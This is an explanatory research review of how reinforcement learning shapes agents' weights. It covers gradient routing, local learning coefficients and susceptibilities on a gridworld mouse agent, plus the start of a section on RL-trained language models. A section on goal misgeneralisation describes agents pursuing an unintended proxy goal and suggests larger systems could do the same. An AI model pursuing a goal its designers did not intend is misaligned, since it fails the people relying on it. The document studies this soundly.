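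All of these weight tests changed a finished network, and none removed the updates from one stretch of training to see whether the behaviour learned in that stretch disappeared. Hu and colleagues came closer by leaving records out during training, and Liu and colleagues by retraining without some of the data, but both measured effects on return or a proxy for it, not on a particular behaviour.

Another approach is to decide in advance where a behaviour will be learned. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) choose which weights each training example may update, so that they can later delete the part of the network that learned from certain examples. They used the method on a reinforcement learner to confine different behaviours to different modules. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the method to language models.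 When a detector flags unwanted behaviour, the update skips the weights that the researchers plan to keep and goes at double strength into a separate set that they can remove. Because the researchers impose the link between updates and behaviour, the method can't reveal where an ordinary agent learned a behaviour. It also depends on someone recognising at least some examples of the behaviour during training.

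## A gridworld agent that learns in stages

The mouse on the open cheese grid changes strategy abruptly during training, and researchers can calculate its regret exactly. Elliott and colleagues used it to test singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, which predicts that the complexity of the solution should jump whenever regret drops suddenly. They measured complexity by how much the weights can vary while still giving the same solution.

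### The environment and the network

The grid is a simplified version of Cheese in the Corner, a maze task from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). Elliott and colleagues removed the inner walls. In a fixed share of episodes the cheese is in the top left corner, and in the rest it is equally likely to be in any of the 121 cells. If the cheese is placed at random in 60% of episodes, it is in the corner about 40% of the time and in any other particular cell about 0.5% of the time.

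The network has 15 convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns in the grid image, followed by a few ordinary layers. The layer sizes add up to about 197,000 parameters. Elliott and colleagues trained it using REINFORCE with Adam, without a baseline or critic. Each update used 9,600 episodes of up to 64 steps, so the gradient estimates should be far less noisy than those Ilyas and colleagues measured at 2,000 steps per update. A full run had 8,138 updates and took about three hours on one graphics card.

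### Three strategies in order

Soon after training begins, the mouse enters the up-or-left phase, in which it moves up half the time and left half the time, wherever it and the cheese are. It always ends up in the top-left corner, but it wastes moves by bumping into walls. It needs an average of 12.5 steps instead of 10 from a cell five rows down and five columns across from the corner, and 20 instead of 10 from the far end of the top row.

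In the corner phase, the mouse takes a shortest path to the corner and passes through the cheese if the cheese is on the way. It reaches the cheese in 29% of all possible arrangements. In the others, it walks to the corner and stays there until time runs out. In the cheese phase, it takes a shortest path to the cheese wherever the cheese is.

Elliott and colleagues call these phases 1, 2b and 3. A few runs also passed through a partial version of the cheese phase, in which the mouse took the best route only when the cheese was on one particular side.

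These policies are simple enough to work out their returns by hand. With a discount factor of 0.98 and a random share of 60%, a mouse that followed each policy exactly would get:

| Phase | Expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Up-or-left | 0.351 | 0.513 |
| Corner | 0.490 | 0.373 |
| Cheese | 0.864 | 0 |

To detect the phases automatically, Elliott and colleagues measured the distance from the mouse's full table of probabilities to the nearest policy that fits each phase's definition. They counted the mouse as being in a phase if that distance was under 15% of the largest possible distance.

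The detector's results depend somewhat on the threshold. Above 16%, it reports the corner phase too early, because the up-or-left policy already falls within the threshold. Below 5%, it finds no phases. Between 12% and 16%, the gap between the starts of the up-or-left and corner phases changes by at most 10%, but at 8.5% it is 43% longer. The detector also can't find a strategy that Elliott and colleagues hadn't already noticed, because they wrote the definitions after looking at many runs.

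### How much room a solution has

Take a network with weights *w*\* at a local minimum of regret, and allow a small extra regret ε. Some nearby weight settings stay within that tolerance, and *V*(ε) is the volume they fill. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, describes how fast this volume shrinks as the tolerance does. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through the relation

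$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

which holds for small ε, apart from a logarithmic factor in some cases.

They give two examples with two weights each. If the loss is *w*₁² + *w*₂², the settings within tolerance form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is *w*₁²*w*₂⁴, the area is proportional to the fourth root of ε, so λ is 1/4. Dividing the tolerance by 100 leaves 1% of the area in the first case and 32% in the second. The second solution's weights therefore need less precise values, and in that sense it is simpler.

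A loss surface shaped like an ordinary bowl, curving upward in every direction, has an LLC of half the number of weights, or about 98,700 for the mouse's network. Real networks have far lower values because many combinations of their weights can change with little or no effect on what the networks compute.

How far a policy's weights can move before its return drops also depends on the direction. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) found "cliffs", sharp drops in return along the policy gradient, at some checkpoints in almost all of the 27 environments they studied. To check that the cliffs were real, they continued training from 12 checkpoints that faced a cliff and 12 that did not. In one setting, A2C, an actor-critic method that, unlike PPO, doesn't clip its policy updates, lost 4% of its return at the cliffs and gained 2.3% at the other checkpoints, while PPO hardly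 changed in either case. The LLC combines all directions into a single number, so it can't show where the cliffs are.

### Estimating the LLC with noise

Nobody can measure a volume in 197,000 dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead disturb the weights with noise and see how much worse the network gets. Starting from the checkpoint *w*\*, the sampler repeats a step of this form:

$$\Delta w = \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(-n\beta\,\nabla G(w) + \frac{w^{*}-w}{\sigma^2}\right) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\;\eta$$

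Here *G* is the regret, estimated from fresh episodes, and ϵ is the step size, unrelated to the tolerance above. The first term lowers the regret, the second pulls the weights back toward the checkpoint, and η is random noise. The number *nβ* sets how strongly the sampler favours low regret over wandering. Elliott and colleagues also rescale the steps for each weight separately. The estimate is

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\,\bigl(\text{average } G \text{ of the sampled weights} - G(w^{*})\bigr)$$

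Elliott and colleagues set *nβ* to 1,000, so an estimate of 28 means that the sampled networks averaged 0.028 more regret than the checkpoint. They ran the sampler five times per checkpoint, for 6,000 steps each time. Measuring one checkpoint took five hours of GPU time, more than training the agent took.

### The trade-off between regret and complexity

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, rather than picking one, and revises those probabilities as data arrive. Usually, a setting gains probability by predicting the data well, but a policy makes no predictions. Elliott and colleagues therefore multiply a setting's prior probability by *e* to the power −*nG*, where *n* is the number of episodes and *G* is the setting's regret estimated from those episodes.

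After *n* episodes, the settings that still count are roughly those within 1/*n* of the best regret in their neighbourhood. Their volume is proportional to (1/*n*) to the power λ. Combining the two effects gives the free energy of a neighbourhood:

$$F \approx nG + \lambda \log n$$

The neighbourhood with the lowest free energy has the most probability. Since *n* grows faster than log *n*, a simple solution with high regret can win at first, but a better and more complex one eventually overtakes it. The two are level when

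$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\text{difference in LLC}}{\text{difference in regret}}$$

If the better solution has an LLC 100 higher and a regret 0.05 lower, the right-hand side is 2,000, which gives *n* ≈ 19,800. At 10,000 episodes, the better solution lowers the regret term by 500 but raises the complexity term by 921, so the learner selects the simple one. At 40,000 episodes, it lowers the regret term by 2,000 and raises the complexity term by 1,060, so the learner selects the better one.

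The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. The odds are even at the crossover, but with 1% more episodes they are more than 7,000 to 1 in favour of the better solution. Elliott and colleagues call this a Bayesian phase transition and predicted a similar pattern in gradient training, where regret would plateau between sudden drops and the LLC would rise at each drop.

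### What the runs showed

Plateaus and sudden drops are weak evidence for the theory, since a two-action softmax agent produces them through saturation alone. The rise in the LLC is a more specific prediction, and it held. Across 25 runs with different random seeds, the estimates were:

| Phase | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Up-or-left | 28 | 6 |
| Corner | 126 | 47 |
| Cheese | 329 | 85 |

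The LLC estimates jumped at the transitions. They also drifted down later in the cheese phase, while the behaviour hardly changed. The norm of the weights rose steadily from about 70 to 77, so weight size does not explain the jumps in the LLC. Elliott and colleagues chose the discount factor and random share for these runs because these values gave the largest proportion of runs with two transitions.

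Part of the rise could come from the measurement itself, because a mouse that earns more has more to lose when noise disturbs its weights. Returns can't be negative, so the estimate can't exceed 1,000 times the current return. That limit is about 351, 490 and 864 for the three policies in order, and the measured means are 8%, 26% and 38% of it. The higher limit therefore doesn't explain the whole increase, though noise may also more easily break a policy that depends on the position of the cheese.

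Elliott and colleagues then varied the discount factor (0.97, 0.98 and 0.99) and the random share (40% to 70%), with 14 or 15 seeds per combination. The mouse always entered the up-or-left phase early. The number of updates it then took to reach the corner phase closely followed the formula

$$-180 + 688\,\alpha + \frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}$$

where α is the random share (as a fraction) and γ is the discount factor. The worst error was about 9%. With α = 0.6, the formula gives 736 updates for γ = 0.97 and 988 for γ = 0.98. Wasted moves cost less when γ is close to 1, so the mouse has less reason to stop bumping into walls.

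Some runs skipped the corner phase and went straight from the up-or-left phase to the cheese phase. This happened in every run with γ = 0.99 and a random share of 60% or 70%, and in some with γ = 0.98 and a share of 70%. The trade-off explains this, since the corner policy is only a small improvement on the up-or-left policy when delays reduce the return only slightly, and going straight to the cheese is a large improvement when the cheese is often outside the corner.

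### Whether the trade-off explains the stages

The formula does less well with actual numbers. For any amount of data, the Bayesian learner prefers the phase with the lowest value of *C* × regret + LLC, where *C* = *n*/log *n*. The calculated regrets and the measured LLCs give:

| *C* | Up-or-left | Corner | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 234 | 276 | 329 |
| 500 | 285 | 313 | 329 |
| 600 | 336 | 350 | 329 |
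| 700 | 387 | 388 | 329 |

With these numbers, the corner phase never has the lowest value. It would do so at some point only if its LLC were below 110. An ideal learner would therefore always skip this phase, but most of the 25 runs passed through it.

The first transition adds about 700 to the LLC per unit of regret removed, while the second adds about 540. Elliott and colleagues compared these ratios within each of the 23 runs where they detected all three phases, to test whether the LLC was just a linear function of regret. They ruled that out (*p* ≈ 0.0001), but the direction of the difference counts against the corner phase.

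This does not contradict the theorem, because the estimates may be wrong. Lau and colleagues checked their method against known values only in deep linear networks, where it was accurate for up to 100 million parameters. They had no true values for an ordinary image classifier, and recommended comparing estimates only between similar models. The error would have to differ between phases, however, because the corner phase would still never have the lowest value if all three estimates were multiplied by the same factor or raised by the same amount.

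The timing is also far off if *n* is the number of episodes. Between the corner and cheese phases, the LLC rises by about 203 and the regret falls by 0.373, which puts the crossover at around 4,600 episodes. That is less than half the number of episodes in a single update. In the run Elliott and colleagues plot, the mouse was still heading for the corner after 2,000 updates, or 19 million episodes.

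The random share doesn't have the expected effect either. A larger share increases the regret that the mouse can remove by leaving the up-or-left phase, so the crossover should come sooner. In the fitted formula, it comes about 69 updates later for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share.

Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how the Bayesian learner relates to gradient training. The learner can shift its probability to any part of weight space at once, while a network has to move in small steps whose direction is based only on its own episodes. The theory correctly predicted that later phases would be more complex, but which phases the mouse visits and how long it stays in each seem to depend on the dynamics of gradient training.

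### Conditions on the theorem and the estimates

The proof assumes that no possible episode earns more than the best expected return from its starting position. This is true on the cheese grid, where each move has a fixed outcome. In a game with dice, a lucky episode can beat the best expected return, and Elliott and colleagues say that covering such cases will take new techniques.

Their network violates two other assumptions. The theorem requires a kind of smoothness that ReLU, the network's activation function, lacks. It also requires that some setting of the weights gives a perfect policy, but a softmax output always gives wrong moves some probability. These violations may be harmless, since a network can come very close to meeting both conditions.

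More seriously, the comparison between phases requires the earlier ones to be local minima of regret, and they may not be. A mouse on the top row that goes up half the time would do better if it went left slightly more often. If a small change in the weights can produce that improvement, the up-or-left phase is not a minimum but something more like the saddle points that Schaul and colleagues found between skills. For minima other than the best one, the theorem also requires a condition on the variance of the regret estimates, which Elliott and colleagues do not report checking.

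The LLC describes the limit as the tolerance shrinks to zero, but the sampler works at a finite distance from the checkpoint. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that measuring an LLC requires choosing the size of the neighbourhood. In the cheese phase, the sampled networks averaged 0.329 more regret than the checkpoint, nearly as much as a mouse in the corner phase. At that distance, the estimate measures how well the policy withstands fairly damaging changes to its weights, which is useful to know but not quite the quantity the theorem describes.

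Different sampler settings would give different numbers. Elliott and colleagues tuned theirs to avoid three problems: the sampler can train the network instead of disturbing it, drift to policies that are no better than any other, or stay so close to the checkpoint that the difference in regret is mostly noise. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) also reports tuning the sampler to make it numerically stable. Its step sizes ranged from 0.0005 to 0.003, and its runs from 400 to 2,000 steps, depending on the experiment. The order of the three phases on the cheese grid is probably reliable because their means are so far apart, but the ratios between them are less certain.

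### A simpler goal that is wrong

Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designer didn't intend. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied it in the original maze version of the task, where going to the corner and going to the cheese require the same moves whenever the cheese is in the corner. They trained agents with PPO and tested them on mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Agents trained in the standard way kept going to the corner unless around 10% of the training mazes had the cheese somewhere else.

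Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen when such mazes are rare, because an agent that ignores the cheese then loses very little return on average. They also tried methods that look for mazes where the agent has high regret and train on them more often, and found that 1% was enough with those methods.

Elliott and colleagues add the complexity of the policy to this explanation. By their formula, a learner can prefer a policy with the wrong goal if that policy is simpler than the one with the right goal by more than *n*/log *n* times the difference in regret. They point out that a mouse whose training stopped at 2,000 updates would have had the wrong goal, and suggest that the same could happen to much larger systems. They think an agent midway through training may be following a quite different strategy from its final one, in which case more training would replace its goal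 instead of refining it.

The formula also shows why it is so damaging for exceptions to be rare. If the random share fell from 60% to 1%, the corner policy's regret would drop from 0.373 to about 0.006, and with the same LLCs the crossover would move from 4,600 episodes to roughly 420,000. Methods that seek out high-regret mazes raise the difference in regret back up, which makes the crossover happen earlier. These absolute numbers are no more reliable than the earlier ones, but the direction of the changes agrees with what Abdel Sadek and colleagues found.

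In the experiment, the network pursued a wrong goal for a long time, and its estimated complexity was lower during that period than after it had learned the right one. The mouse eventually moved on from the wrong goal to the cheese phase in at least 23 of the 25 runs. "Go to the corner" also doesn't fully describe the middle strategy, because the mouse already noticed cheese along its route.

The experiment also doesn't establish that the mouse learned to go to the corner first because doing so was simpler. The cheese was in the corner far more often than anywhere else, and REINFORCE strengthens whatever succeeds often. One way to separate the two explanations would be to put the cheese in the centre of the grid, instead of the corner, in 40% of episodes. The centre would then be as common a location as the corner was, but the mouse could no longer get there by moving up or left from every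 position. If it still learned to go to the centre before it learned to follow the cheese, frequency would be the better explanation.

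## Changes in the weights while behaviour stays the same

On the cheese grid, the network's estimated complexity kept slowly falling late in training, although the mouse was already taking shortest paths to the cheese. To find out what was still changing, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, disturbed the network one part at a time and checked in which starting situations performance fell most. They argue that this reveals features of the network's development that nobody could detect from the policy alone.

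### The complexity of one layer

Elliott and colleagues divide the network's 197,444 parameters into six parts. Three convolutional blocks process the image of the grid and have 97,600 parameters between them. Two ordinary layers have another 98,816, and the output layer, which produces the scores for the four moves, has 1,028.

The LLC of one part is estimated by freezing all the other weights and letting the noisy sampler change only the weights in that part. The estimate is again 1,000 times the resulting rise in average regret.

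The LLCs of a network's parts don't add up to the LLC of the whole network. Suppose a network has two weights, both at zero, and its regret is *w*₁²*w*₂². Changing either weight alone leaves the regret at zero, so each has an LLC of 0, but the two together have an LLC of 1/2. A low LLC for one layer therefore doesn't prove that it is unimportant.

### Susceptibility

Susceptibility separates the starting situations that the layer LLC averages over. The idea comes from *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied how parts of small language models respond when the training text shifts slightly, for example toward computer code. On the cheese grid, the shift makes one starting arrangement of mouse and cheese slightly more common.

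A theorem from physics makes it unnecessary to retrain the agent for each of the 14,520 arrangements, which would be impractical. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) illustrates the theorem with a simulated magnet, a 20 by 20 grid of sites that each point up or down and tend to point the same way as their neighbours. A wall with one small gap divides the grid into two halves. We could find out which half a site interacts with by pushing it and seeing what responds, but we can also find this out from the random flips of the undisturbed magnet. At intermediate temperatures, a site's direction covaried more than 25 times as strongly with its own half as with the other.

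For the network, the sampler's noise plays the role of the random flips. The susceptibility of part *C* to starting situation *s* is

$$\chi_C(s) = \mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\Delta G_C,\; G - G_s\bigr)$$

where Δ*G*_C is the rise in regret when noise disturbs only that part, *G* is the ordinary regret, and *G*ₛ is the regret if every episode started in *s*. The difference *G* − *G*ₛ is how much the regret would fall if *s* replaced all the other starts.

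In practice, Elliott and colleagues estimate the covariance from two kinds of samples:

$$\hat{\chi}_C(s) = \bigl\langle \Delta G\,(G - G_s)\bigr\rangle_C - \bigl\langle \Delta G\bigr\rangle_C\,\bigl\langle G - G_s\bigr\rangle_{\text{all}}$$

Angle brackets mark averages over the sampled networks. Noise disturbs only part *C* where the subscript is *C*, and the whole network where it is "all". Suppose the checkpoint has zero regret, noise in one layer always raises the average regret to 0.05, and noise in the whole network raises it to 0.30. One situation always suffers twice as much as the average and another half as much:

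| Situation | Regret with layer noise | Regret with whole-network noise | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 × (−0.05) − 0.05 × (−0.30) = +0.0125 |
| Robust | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.05 × 0.025 − 0.05 × 0.15 = −0.00625 |

Elliott and colleagues interpret a positive value to mean that the layer would become more complex if the situation were more common, and a negative value to mean that it would become simpler. The example suggests a plainer reading, that noise easily disrupts performance in situations with positive values but not in those with negative values. Their data fit this reading. Early in the cheese phase, the susceptibility of each direction had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with its regret under whole-network noise. Some of that correlation is expected because the formula includes the same regret.

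The sign also depends on mixing the two kinds of noise. If both terms used layer noise, a fragile situation would usually get a negative value instead. The interpretation in terms of fragility or robustness is therefore safer than the claim about complexity.

### Learning to use the picture

Elliott and colleagues measured all six parts throughout training in ten runs with a random share of 60%. The spread of the susceptibilities changed greatly between phases:

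| Stage of training | Standard deviation of susceptibilities |
|---|---|
| Up-or-left phase | 0.00035 |
| Corner phase | 0.0031 |
| Start of the cheese phase | 0.0119 |
| End of the cheese phase | 0.0022 |

In the up-or-left phase, the mouse acts the same way whatever the picture shows. Noise in the convolutional blocks has little effect, and the last two layers account for most of the complexity. The convolutional blocks explain only 1.2% of the variance in susceptibilities.

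The network has to use the picture to enter the corner phase, at least to avoid bumping into walls. The LLCs of the convolutional blocks rise sharply and become the largest. A single principal component, made up mostly of those blocks, explains about 90% or more of the variance. These results are a good check that the method can find the layers a policy depends on, though anyone who saw the mouse start to respond to its position could have guessed which layers had become important.

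Elliott and colleagues also see signs of "latent geometric understanding" in the up-or-left phase. The susceptibilities distinguish starts where the mouse can reach the cheese from starts where it can't, even though the policy treats them all alike. But this distinction may come from the regret formula rather than the network. If the mouse never reaches the cheese from some start, small disturbances barely change its return there, so a table of probabilities with no information about the grid's geometry would show the same distinction.

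### Removing twenty starting positions

Among the starts where the up-or-left mouse normally gets no reward, two small groups had susceptibilities about four times as large as the rest. In one group, the mouse starts on the top row and the cheese is directly below the top-left corner. In the other, the mouse starts on the left edge and the cheese is directly to the right of that corner.

From these starts on the top row, the mouse soon reaches the corner and keeps bumping into the walls, just one cell away from the cheese. If it has a 1% chance of moving down by mistake at each step, it has a 39% chance of finding the cheese within 50 steps. If the cheese is two cells below the corner, the mouse has to make two such mistakes in quick succession, and the chance of finding it is about 1%.

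Elliott and colleagues predicted that these starts help the network reach the cheese phase, and tested this by leaving them out of training. There are only about 20 such starts, so at a random share of 60% they account for roughly eight of the 9,600 episodes in each update. As a control, the researchers instead removed the mirror-image starts around the bottom-right corner.

| Training | In the cheese phase by update 5,000 | By the end of training |
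|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 35% | 96 of 105 runs |
| Mirror-image starts removed | 37% | 89 of 100 runs |
| Near misses removed | 18% | 67 of 100 runs |

This is the paper's best evidence, because a pattern in the measurements led to a prediction about training and the prediction held. The effect is also surprisingly large for so few episodes. The near misses are not essential for reaching the cheese phase, since two thirds of the runs reached it without them.

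The control is less convincing because a mouse that moves up or left moves away from the bottom-right corner, so the mirror-image starts aren't near misses. The experiment shows that the flagged starts matter, but not that finding them required looking inside the network. On this grid, a researcher might well get the same list by making the policy slightly more random, recalculating the exact return from every start, and seeing where it improves most.

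### Two groups of situations

When the mouse enters the cheese phase, the susceptibilities split into two groups according to where the mouse starts. One group covers starts to the right of the cheese, below it, or both. The other covers all remaining starts, and its susceptibilities are now large and positive. The mouse handles both kinds of start about equally well, so the split does not show up in the return.

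The first group consists of the starts that the corner policy already handled, because heading for the corner also took the mouse toward the cheese. Elliott and colleagues hypothesise that the network keeps a simple routine for these starts and adds a more complex one for the rest. They mean that some weights matter much more for one group than for the other, not that the network literally contains two programs.

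The network could also be more robust in the first group of situations simply because it has seen them more often. This group makes up 29% of all arrangements but 57.5% of training episodes, because the cheese is so often in the corner.

The measurement also favours common situations. The sampler tends to avoid weight settings with high regret, and it counts each start in proportion to how often it occurs, so it avoids damage to common starts more than damage to rare ones. When Elliott and colleagues ran the sampler with all starts equally likely, the two groups no longer appeared consistently, even in fully trained networks. The split in these agents therefore depends partly on how the researchers measured it.

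### Simplification during the cheese phase

Over the rest of training, the two groups moved together and the susceptibilities shrank. The spread fell by a factor of 7.1 on average across the ten runs. (Dividing the averages in the table above gives 5.4, because 7.1 is the average of the ratios calculated for each run.) The return stayed nearly constant. Elliott and colleagues conclude that training was simplifying how the network computed an almost fixed policy.

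The fall in susceptibility adds little information beyond the fall in the LLC. In a larger set of 30 runs with the same settings, the LLC dropped to 36% of its initial value in the median run. The main terms of the susceptibility formula multiply two amounts of regret caused by noise. If both shrink to 36%, their product shrinks to 13%, nearly an eightfold fall. The sevenfold fall in susceptibility is therefore about what we would expect if the whole network had simply become less sensitive to noise.

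The same shrinkage brings the two groups closer together even if their relative positions don't change. Dividing the distance between their centres by the spread within them corrects for this. The raw distance fell almost without interruption (rank correlation with time of −0.96), but the corrected distance fell much less steadily (−0.52). The groups probably do merge, but less clearly than they appear to in the plots.

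As another check, the researchers estimated the total curvature of the regret around each checkpoint, which should fall if the solution is becoming flatter. The results depended on how they had trained the agents:

| Random share in training | Runs in which the LLC fell | Median LLC, end ÷ start | Runs in which curvature fell | Median curvature, end ÷ start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 of 30 | 0.52 | 16 of 30 | 0.87 |
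| 60% | 29 of 30 | 0.36 | 19 of 30 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 28 of 28 | 0.27 | 28 of 28 | 0.43 |

With a random share of 100%, both measures agree. With 50%, curvature fell in just over half of the runs. Outside uniform training, curvature therefore only weakly supports the coordinated decline that Elliott and colleagues describe across all their measures. The LLC itself fell very consistently.

### Favoured directions without a favoured corner

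With a random share of 100%, the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere, and the mouse enters the cheese phase directly. The network usually treats some directions differently from others, even though nothing in the task distinguishes left from right or up from down.

Elliott and colleagues trained 101 such agents and measured the susceptibilities of the second ordinary layer after 2,000 updates. For starts where the mouse is in the same row or column as the cheese, they called a direction (up, down, left or right) distinguished if nearly all its susceptibilities were lower than nearly all those of the diagonal starts. One or two directions were distinguished in 79% of the runs. Up and left were each distinguished in about 30% of runs, right in 22% and down in 20%.

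The task and its set of optimal policies are symmetric, but each trained network is asymmetric in its own way. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking. For example, a pencil balanced on its point has no preferred direction, but it has to fall in one.

The direction could depend on the random starting weights or on the episodes the agent plays. To test which, the researchers chose one run that favoured right and one that favoured left, and trained more agents from each run's starting weights with different random episodes. Every rerun favoured the same direction as the original. They also compared the full patterns of susceptibilities, using a distance measure where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated. The average distance was 0.024 between runs with the same starting weights and 0.971 between runs with different ones.

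The experiment used only two sets of starting weights, but the results are clear. They differ from those for Geodesic's softmax agents, where the early batches decided which of two equally good actions an agent came to prefer. Those agents started with no preference between the actions, whereas a network with random weights already treats directions differently before training. Elliott and colleagues add that their very large batches leave little chance variation, and that the episodes might matter more in other environments.

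Training data can override the starting weights. When the researchers drew 20% of the starts from those with the mouse directly to the right of the cheese, right became the only distinguished direction in 60 of 100 runs, compared with the usual rate of around 15%. With 30%, it did so in 77 of 100. They measured all these agents with equally likely starts, so the sampler's bias toward common situations can't explain the difference. The result supports the idea that practice in a situation makes the agent's behaviour there robust.

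### Steering the network's activity

All these measurements rely on disturbing the weights. For an independent test, Elliott and colleagues changed the network's internal activity instead. They recorded a layer's activity *a* with the mouse and cheese in place, then moved the cheese to the opposite side of the mouse and recorded the new activity *a*′. Next they restored the cheese to its original position and added part of the difference:

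$$a + s\,(a' - a)$$

The activity is unchanged at *s* = 0, and at *s* = 1 it is exactly what the layer would produce with the cheese on the other side, so the mouse should turn around. The researchers looked for the smallest *s* at which the network's top choice was no longer the move toward the cheese. They reasoned that if the network handles the distinguished directions with a more specialised routine, those directions should need a larger *s*.

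In the uniformly trained agents, distinguished directions were harder to steer than the others in the second ordinary layer. Their threshold was 0.076 higher on average, and the difference was positive in 76% of runs. The last convolutional block and the first ordinary layer gave similar results. The second convolutional block showed no clear effect, and in the first one the distinguished directions were slightly easier to steer. The effect is statistically solid but modest, since *s* = 1 corresponds to a complete reversal of the activity.

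Agents trained with a random share of 50% are harder to interpret. Their distinguished directions were also harder to steer, but right and down resisted steering in nearly every run, whether or not the susceptibilities had flagged them. Elliott and colleagues tried to predict steering resistance in 64 of these runs. At the start of the cheese phase, whether a direction was right or down explained 25% of the variation, and adding susceptibilities measured with equally likely starts raised this to 28%. At the end of training, adding them raised the share explained from 42% to 44%. Most of what the susceptibilities predicted was therefore already predictable from the layout of the training task.

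The steering results also complicate the account of simplification. By the end of uniform training, the susceptibilities identified distinguished directions in only 2 of 97 runs, down from 80 of 101 earlier. Yet the advantage of the directions identified early had grown from 0.076 to 0.127. If training had erased the lopsidedness, those directions should no longer have resisted steering. Something about the asymmetry survived and grew, even though the susceptibilities stopped detecting it. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but do not resolve it.

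### Whether the weights remember the corner phase

With a random share of 50% and a discount factor of 0.99, some agents go through the corner phase and others skip it. If the network keeps a simple routine from that phase, the two kinds of agent should still differ internally after both have learned to go to the cheese.

Elliott and colleagues compared 79 runs that visited the corner phase with 25 that skipped it. At the end of training, the runs that had visited it showed a larger difference between starts with the mouse below and to the right of the cheese and the other diagonal starts (*p* = 0.00016). The weights seemed to still contain a trace of an abandoned strategy.

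But agents that visited the corner phase also tended to reach the cheese phase later, so their susceptibilities had less time to shrink. When the researchers compared each agent 6,000 updates after it entered the cheese phase, the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.15), and the correlation with the length of the corner phase weakened from −0.37 to −0.22. Time spent in the cheese phase therefore explains most of the original difference.

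Right and down resisted steering more in agents that had skipped the corner phase than in agents that had visited it. At the end of training, their advantage over left and up was 0.30 in agents that had skipped the phase and 0.18 in agents that had visited it. This is evidence against an inherited routine, which should have made right and down resist steering more in the agents that had visited the phase. The data are consistent with the two groups of situations at the start of the cheese phase being either a temporary effect of the transition or a real difference in routine that training soon removes.

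### How well behaviour could explain the changes

Whether these changes are visible in behaviour depends on how finely one measures it. The phase detector allows for a fair amount of change. A mouse would be right at the threshold for the cheese phase if it had a 15% chance of making one particular wrong move in every situation, or if it always went the wrong way in about 2% of situations. Regret is a finer measure, but it can also stay almost flat while the move probabilities change.

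Suppose a mouse makes the right move with a probability of 95%, and later in training with 99.9%. At 95%, it wastes about one step on average on a ten-step route, which lowers its return by only 2%. But between the two stages, the gap between the network's scores for the right and wrong moves grows from 2.9 to 6.9. A disturbance that reduces the gap by 4 would make the mouse prefer the wrong move at the earlier stage, but not at the later one. As the gap grows, the LLC and the susceptibilities would fall even if the network had not reorganised anything. The two-action softmax agent shows that such gaps keep growing long after the learning curve has levelled off.

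Confidence could also explain the steering results, since a larger gap between actions takes more steering to overcome. If the network is more confident in some directions, those directions would appear more robust in both tests. This would be visible in the full table of action probabilities. The reported measures of simplification include the LLC, curvature, the distance between groups and the unevenness of regret under noise, but not the size of these gaps.

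But confidence alone probably doesn't explain everything. If it drove both results, the differences between directions should have grown or shrunk together in the two tests, but in the uniformly trained agents the susceptibility differences faded while the steering differences grew. In their first study of the grid, Elliott and colleagues also estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. The corner and cheese policies have the same regret in those episodes, yet the estimate often spiked or changed direction sharply at the transition between them. Those estimates varied much more than the usual ones, so this is only suggestive evidence of a hidden change.

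A direct test would be to train a second network, from different starting weights, to copy the first one's probabilities in all 14,520 situations. If the copy matched those probabilities very closely but favoured different directions, its susceptibilities would contain information that the policy doesn't. If it favoured the same directions, the policy would probably explain the pattern.

The evidence also comes from a single environment and largely from one research group, Timaeus. Elliott and colleagues did not systematically check whether the groups of situations depend on the sampler's settings. The sampling took about 9,000 hours of GPU time, three times as much as training the agents took, even though this grid is small enough to calculate regret exactly. They also tried informally to use the susceptibilities to design training data that would change how the groups separate, but the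 results were not clear enough to pursue.

Researchers have applied related methods to language models with up to 9 billion parameters, but it is still unclear what the measurements mean. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports that earlier work at that size had not distinguished the LLC estimate from Fisher information, a standard measure of how strongly a model's outputs depend on its parameters. It is also unclear whether the LLC estimates for the mouse measure anything beyond this sensitivity. A simpler measure of sensitivity, calculated separately for each layer and starting situation, might reveal the same groups with much less computation.

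## Weight changes when language models are trained by reinforcement learning

The agents described so far started from random weights and learned everything from reward. A language model can already write fluent text when reinforcement learning begins, because its developers first trained it to predict huge amounts of text. This difference makes language models a useful test of whether the patterns in small agents are general.

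In most of the work discussed here, the model solves mathematics or programming problems and a program checks its answers. The usual algorithm, GRPO, has no critic. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the update makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

### Weights that appear unchanged

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public copies of models from before and after reinforcement learning. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001, and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

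The researchers then repeated the training with two algorithms, this time updating only the weights that had changed in the first run. The resulting models scored slightly higher than those from the first run, and every weight ended within 0.0001 of its earlier final value. That tolerance is fairly loose, because at a learning rate of 0.000003, typical for this kind of training, a weight would need about 33 full steps in the same direction to move that far.

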